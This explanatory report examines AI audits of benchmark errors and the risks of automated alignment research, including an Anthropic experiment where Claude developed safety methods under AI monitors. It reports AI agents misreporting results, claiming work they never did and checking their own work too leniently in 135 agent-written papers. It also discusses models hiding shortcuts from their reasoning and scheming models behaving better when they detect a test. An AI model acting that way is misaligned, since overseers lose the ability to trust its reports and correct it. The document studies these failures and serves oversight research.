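Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The audit reported a major issue in 25.7 percent of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1 percent. A major issue is one that expertise can't overcome, such as missing information or scoring code that tests for something not in the instructions. At their estimate of about 60 cents per task, auditing the whole collection would cost roughly $20,000.

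| Field | Tasks audited | Share with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest average share of flagged tasks, but the share varied widely. The auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks in one safety benchmark and 6 of 200 in another. An auditor that flags nearly every task may have found one flaw that affects them all, or it may have misinterpreted the benchmark.

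The hand checks can't settle this for safety benchmarks, because none of the 12 benchmarks in the main check tested safety. In that check, reviewers fully agreed with 73 percent of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. Full agreement was higher, at 92 percent, when the auditor could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, but that figure comes from only 25 findings on one coding benchmark.

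A more independent check comes from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, who had proposed fixes for 21 separate issues without seeing the audit. The auditor had found 14 of these issues, or 17 including partial matches. It also found 15 of the BIXBench issues, compared with 13 for BenchGuard using the same model. BenchGuard found 20 when it pooled five models, so on this benchmark several quick readings found more issues than a single, more thorough investigation.

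### Corrections that raise scores and corrections that lower them

To see how much the defects mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks and recalculated published scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, removing the tasks with major issues raised the leading score from 79.2 to 84.1 percent. Removing those with minor issues too raised it to 90.8 percent. The top three systems kept their ranks, but some others moved by as many as eight places.

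Removing flagged tasks will raise scores even if the auditor has mistaken difficult tasks for unfair ones. Wang and colleagues show that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which makes this mistake somewhat less of a concern. ScienceAgentBench's developers, whose benchmark Tu and colleagues also audited, repaired the flagged tasks instead of removing them. The scores they reported changed by no more than two percentage points, and one fell.

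Scores can also be too high because scoring code sometimes accepts wrong work. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent read the instructions and wrote extra tests for requirements that the attempt might have missed. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it. Another agent then checked that the instructions called for what the test required.

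Under the new tests, 34.4 percent of the apparent successes failed, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate fell from 80.5 to 74.4 percent, whereas Wang and colleagues' analysis had raised the leading score on that benchmark by 5 to 12 points. These figures concern different systems, but they show that an audit can raise or lower a score depending on which errors it covers.

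For four of their six benchmarks, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They would therefore have missed any question in these benchmarks where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong key. Yao and colleagues could miss errors in the reference solution because they relied on it to be right. If it silently dropped two samples, a test that required all the samples would fail on the reference solution, and their method would discard the test.

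Testers can check scoring code more directly by giving it answers they know to be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that removed one piece of the correct solution to each of 106 coding tasks. In 36 of them, the damaged solution still received full marks. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, running the scoring code confirmed that it accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one in 27 of 82 tasks. Testers who plant errors in the answers instead of the benchmark know that any damaged answer that passes reveals a fault in the scoring.

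### An incomplete list of known errors

The 24 errors that experts identified in BIXBench occurred naturally, so the experts' list may be incomplete. If the 50 tasks contain 40 defects, and the auditors found 20 of the 24 on the list but only five of the other 16, the auditors' recall would be 63 percent (25 of 40) rather than 83 percent (20 of 24).

Recall could well be lower on errors that experts overlooked, because whatever makes an error hard for a person to notice may also make it hard for a model to notice. That isn't certain, since people can overlook errors that are easy for a model. Tu and colleagues suggest that people stop noticing the hidden choices in programs they write, such as the exclusion of KL3 and WL3, because those choices seem obvious to them.

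If all five serious contradictions that the experts missed are real, the fish-counting method gives an estimated total of 30 defects (24 × 25 / 20). The total would be higher if both lists consist mostly of easy errors.

The list also consists mostly of incomplete instructions, which account for 21 of its 24 issues. The other three are mistakes in the reference answer or program. Finding 20 of the 24 is therefore good evidence that the models can spot vague instructions, but weak evidence that they can spot a wrong calculation.

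The 12 known defects in ScienceAgentBench are even less suitable for measuring recall, because BenchGuard's own audit found them. The benchmark's creators confirmed that all 12 were real, which is good evidence of precision on those findings. Opus found ten of them, but the list could include only errors that an AI audit had already caught.

Human reviewers can face a similar problem. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used AI to search records of agents' work for benchmark flaws. They found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people were unlikely to catch unaided. The reviewers who judged the paper's final test could see what the AI had reported. That probably helped them recognise real flaws, but it also made them more likely to find flaws the AI had found than ones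 it had missed.

Incomplete lists of known errors also make precision look lower than it is. The audit of Terminal-Bench 2 flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' fixes didn't cover. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings from seven of those tasks and fully agreed with eight. All eight would have counted as false alarms if scored only against the maintainers' list.

### Why benchmarks are easier to audit than field data

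A benchmark's files usually include its instructions, reference program and scoring code, so an auditor can compare what the author asked for with what the code does. The asylum study's code was also public, but the information about withdrawn applications was in government records. Benchmark tasks also tend to be small enough to examine one at a time, unlike most replication packages.

An auditor can also experiment on a benchmark by scoring a case whose right answer is obvious. Jiang scored a motionless robot, for which the right number of falls was zero. Field data seldom include such a case.

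Detecting some benchmark errors takes outside knowledge. One multiple-choice question shows a fresco of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key gives a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence. Auto Benchmark Audit caught this error because its model could draw on some art history. Real data in a benchmark can also contain errors that leave no trace. BenchGuard's model received only a description of the input data, so it could not have detected whether a laboratory had swapped the labels on two BIXBench samples.

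Having everything in the files helps less with safety benchmarks, because many of their answers are human judgements. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) audited 24 benchmarks that test for failures such as flattering users or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Eight had defects that changed the yes-or-no label. Four of these came from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, and their labels depended on facts missing from the material being judged.

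Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, records which of two AI responses a person found more helpful or less harmful. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched its test set for labels that clashed with those of similar conversations, then asked a language model to judge the suspicious ones. The model confirmed 191 errors among 8,552 pairs, and three models from different families unanimously confirmed 38. Models trained to be helpful and harmless disagreed with the human label on 73 to 83 percent of the 191, so the benchmark counted those judgements as wrong when they may have been better than the labels. But the evidence against the labels also comes from AI models, and there is no reference program or official count to check it against. When people and models disagree about which response is more harmful, resolving the disagreement requires deciding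 what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

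## What missed errors would cost in automated alignment research

A wrong label in a safety benchmark can do more harm when an AI agent uses the score to decide what to try next. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which an agent already worked this way. Claude invented ways to make other models behave better and kept those that scored well on safety benchmarks.

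### Claude as an alignment researcher

The experiment covered ten alignment failures, such as deceiving users or obeying harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a leaderboard. In each round, a copy of Claude did the following:

1. It read earlier research and the results so far, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method, before there were any results to explain.
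3. It submitted its code to AI monitors. They rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers, and methods whose code didn't match the paper.
4. It trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks.

A method's score is the share of the safety gap it closes, where the gap is the difference between the original model's benchmark result and a perfect one. A method that raises a model from 60 percent to 90 gains 30 of the 40 missing points, so it closes 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises a method for doing poorly on any one of them. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is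 40 percent.

On this measure, Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
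| Jailbreaks | Obeys harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
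| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard improved the model's score on the benchmarks Claude was optimising and also on one it had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to generate scenarios that might make another misbehave.

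Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt scored 65 percent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. AI companies may eventually rely on this arrangement, with each generation of models helping to align the next.

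### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human idea.

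Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and revise them, while Claude tried about 150 methods for each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. If 150 methods were each expected to get half the answers right on a 200-question test, the top score would typically overstate that method's accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

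The headline comparison on deception exaggerates the difference further. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average and six human researchers closed 20 percent. But Claude's figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all the proposals. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of work in which people choose the benchmarks, Claude searches for methods, and people refine what it finds. Claude costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Under this division, though, a mistake in a benchmark could misdirect the entire search.

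### A benchmark instead of a fallible person

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". But fallible people choose the benchmarks, and people or AI models produce the labels and scoring code. Using a benchmark to judge the agents' work removes one opportunity for human error but makes errors in the benchmark's data and code matter more.

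Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. The average benchmark had around 200 test examples. If 20 of 200 labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 94 percent of the time. If only eight were wrong, it would include none of them about a third of the time.

Claude never saw the test questions, so it couldn't learn individual wrong labels, but it could still learn to exploit a systematic fault. For example, if the scoring code counted every answer containing "I'm not certain" as honest, a method that taught the model to add this phrase to its lies would raise the score. Testing on a second benchmark would expose the problem, unless that benchmark had the same fault.

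In the power-seeking experiment, the benchmarks Claude optimised and the one it never saw both used MACHIAVELLI, the set of text-based games in which the *Just Ask Jev* audit found faulty labels. The unseen test used different games, so it could reveal a method that worked only on the original ones, but it might miss a labelling error common to both. The power-seeking score may still be correct, since Chen and colleagues may have used the labels differently.

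The experiment's check on general ability shows how a test can give too much reassurance even when its data are correct. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Anthropic's summary therefore says the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". But scores for following instructions fell in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that it rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't rule out a smaller loss.

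### What the records revealed about 135 AI-written papers

Claude didn't have to report its own scores in this experiment, because a separate program calculated and posted them. In more open-ended research, agents run experiments and write up the results themselves, which leaves more room for data errors.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *Into the Unknown*, working mainly with scientists from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-up projects to papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and specified what a successful follow-up had to include. Nine AI agents attempted every project, producing 135 papers with their code and logs. GPT-6-Astra checked each paper against the scientists' requirements. No paper met all of them, and 114 failed a separate check on whether the paper honestly described the work.

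| Problem | Papers affected | What would usually reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and the code disagree | 90 | The code |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Result files and logs |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 | Logs |
| The agent used test data while developing its method | 23 | The code |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Sometimes the paper alone |
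| Results for the existing method are misreported | 15 | Result files |
| Typed-in results appear as calculated ones | 2 | The code |

Many papers had more than one problem. A reviewer with only the manuscript would have missed most of them. For example, if a paper claims 400 rounds of training but the log shows 320, a reviewer can't find the error without the log.

Lee and colleagues also read the work records behind 64 of the papers and found that the agents had checked themselves too leniently in 58. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at each of two settings, but its script ran them at only one. Claude then wrote a program to check that nothing was missing, but the program used the script's own list of experiments, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete although four planned experiments had never run. An auditor would have had to compare the results with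 the original plan to find the omission.

The figure of 114 depends partly on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on the honesty check, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. But both judges found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so it is less likely that GPT-6-Astra was simply favouring its own company's models.

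### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of the 211 numbers that were results, 53 lacked proper support. Only six of those 53 did not appear in the files as results. The other 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score came from the older method that the new one was supposed to beat.

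This resembles a merge error, in which a baby's correct weight ends up beside the wrong hospital's temperature. Checking that the number exists somewhere isn't enough to catch it. The team compared that simple check with two others:

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number appear anywhere in the results? | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the three likeliest sources | 95% | 36% |
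| A program that also compares the labels around the number | 49% | 13% |

Claude caught 28 of the 47 misplaced numbers, or 60 percent, and accepted the other 19. It might have done better with access to all the files. The program missed fewer errors but could confirm only about half of the supported numbers. Of the 129 numbers that the team hadn't used to tune the checks, Claude and the program both accepted 52, and 51 of those were right. A person could check the numbers on which they disagree.

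None of the 15 projects was about alignment, but a safety assessment written by agents would depend on the same kind of reporting. A company could misjudge a new model if the assessment listed an older, safer model's deception rate as the new model's.

### When the right answer is a matter of judgement

Bowkis and colleagues give five main reasons to expect undetected errors in automated alignment research to be common and harmful. Their argument doesn't depend on agents sabotaging research on purpose, which would require further safeguards.

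It begins with the claim that parts of alignment research are hard for anyone to judge. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to decide how much the substitutes reveal about the model's behaviour after release. Human judgement on such questions may be systematically wrong, which would also make it a poor guide for training agents to answer them.

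Data errors mostly don't have this problem. Suppose a company tests a model in 1,000 conversations. The model deceives the user in 40, and another 60 time out. If the scoring code counts the unfinished conversations as honest, the reported deception rate is 4 percent. An auditor can find the 60 blank results in seconds.

Deciding how to count the 60 unfinished conversations is harder. Leaving them out gives a rate of 4.3 percent, but if the model was deceptive in all 60, the rate is 10 percent. Long conversations may be more likely both to time out and to contain deception, so leaving out the unfinished ones could make the rate look too low. An audit agent can rerun them with more time, but it can't tell from these data alone whether staged conversations predict how the model will treat real users.

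Some of these judgements can become routine checks. An auditor can list the situations that matter, such as a user asking for medical advice or a manager demanding good news, and count the tests of each, rather than ask whether a company has tested a model "enough". This would expose gaps in the testing only for situations on the list, and Claude Fable 5's completion check failed because its list was too short.

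### Errors that get past the reviewers

The next claim is that review raises the share of errors that are hard for reviewers to catch. Suppose agents make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors but only 10 percent of the subtle ones. Eight obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share rises from 20 to 69 percent. If developers also train agents on the reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice.

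A badly aimed penalty could have a similar effect. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions 20 of these shortcuts in its written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. If developers penalise it for the shortcuts it mentions, it may learn to stop mentioning them without taking any fewer. It might then mention only five of the 30, and anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by three quarters.

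That would be a training error, not a data error. The count of openly discussed shortcuts could still be accurate, so an auditor who only recounted them would find nothing wrong, but the count would have become a worse measure of what the model was doing.

Data checks have an advantage here because they don't have to depend on anyone's approval. A program can test whether a join has duplicated rows even if no reviewer would have noticed. But if developers train research agents to satisfy a particular auditor, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that this auditor misses, and its recall from earlier tests will overstate the share of errors it catches. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping a second auditor whose findings never feed into training, as Chen and colleagues did when they kept one benchmark hidden from Claude.

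The Carnegie Mellon papers may show what happens when a check covers only the most prominent results. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did almost as well as GPT-5.6-Sol's on the honesty check, which looked at only a few numbers in each paper. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues used their program to trace the papers' numbers, it could trace only 14 percent of Opus 5.5's, compared with 63 percent of GPT-5.6-Sol's. They hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly while many of its other numbers were hard to trace. The program fails to confirm many correct numbers, so the other 86 percent aren't necessarily wrong.

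People may also check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones, as Quiggin suspected in the dispute over temperature records. Suppose a safety programme contains 50 data errors that make a model look dangerous and 50 that make it look safe. If researchers find 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, 10 errors remain in the first group and 40 in the second. Even random mistakes would then bias the assessment towards finding the model safe. An audit agent could help by checking reassuring results as thoroughly as alarming ones.

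### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Their example is an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model can see that name, it may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. Its answers would be recorded accurately, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

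Many data checks can catch an error no matter how strange its cause. In one of the Carnegie Mellon papers, an agent reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many of a certain quantum operation, but the 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds. An auditor can see that the two numbers measure different things without knowing why the agent confused them.

Unfamiliar mistakes are a bigger problem when catching them depends on someone thinking of the right test. People check time zones because they have misread them before, but nobody would have had a standard check for an AI system that treats all genes beginning with "CD" as one family. Developers can add such cases to their tests as they find them, but new kinds of mistakes may keep appearing as the agents change. A high score on last year's planted errors may therefore be weak evidence about this year's agents.

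### One mistake in many results

Shared assumptions, like shared training, can lead agents to make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a model safe but rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

Anthropic's experiment shows how easily this can happen with data. All 1,601 methods, whichever failure they targeted, had to pass the same check on general ability, which used a fixed set of 700 questions and prompts. An error in that set could have affected the verdict on any of them. The agents working on each failure also shared a literature survey and could build on one another's code. Ninety-eight percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique.

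Keeping the agents apart would make their errors less alike, but it could also slow the research. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, they closed 17.1 percent of the sycophancy gap, down from 23.3 percent. The comparison used only one run of each kind, so the difference may be partly chance.

A data error shared by many experiments is easier to deal with than a mistaken theory shared by many papers, because software can record which experiments used which files. If an auditor finds a mislabelled file, the company can correct it, list every affected result and rerun those experiments. There is no similar record of which papers depend on an unstated assumption. But if auditors tend to miss the same errors, they may all overlook the mislabelled file, and ten reports that find no errors could then provide little more assurance than one.

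### Finding the error in time

Bowkis and colleagues' last concern is that alignment researchers lack a safe way to learn from failure. In the plan they criticise, each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. If every assessment had an independent 5 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad assessment in ten generations would be about 40 percent. A single bad assessment could undermine later ones, because a model that passed by mistake would help to assess its successor.

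A company can learn from data errors before they cause a disaster. Before releasing anything, it can rerun an experiment, send its files to another team, or plant errors to test the auditor. Data errors are therefore a weaker example of the problem than a mistaken belief about how a model will behave in the real world.

The company still has to find the error before it acts on the result. The climate study with the faulty Uzbek data had been in print for 20 months when its authors retracted it. AI companies now release new leading models every few months, so a correction to a safety assessment that took as long could arrive after the company had replaced the model.

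Researchers who know that AI-written work contains many errors may trust it less. A thousand AI-written papers might then change their minds no more than a few carefully checked ones would, and missed errors would mostly waste effort instead of causing a dangerous release. A good audit agent is more valuable in this situation, since it would let researchers use more of that work. False reassurance is also more dangerous, because researchers could respond to a clean audit report by abandoning the caution that had been protecting them.

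For example, a company might plan to have a second team repeat a key safety experiment, even though this would cause a month's delay. If the company overestimates its auditor's recall on natural errors, it may cancel the repeat after a clean report and lose its best remaining chance to find a missed error before release.
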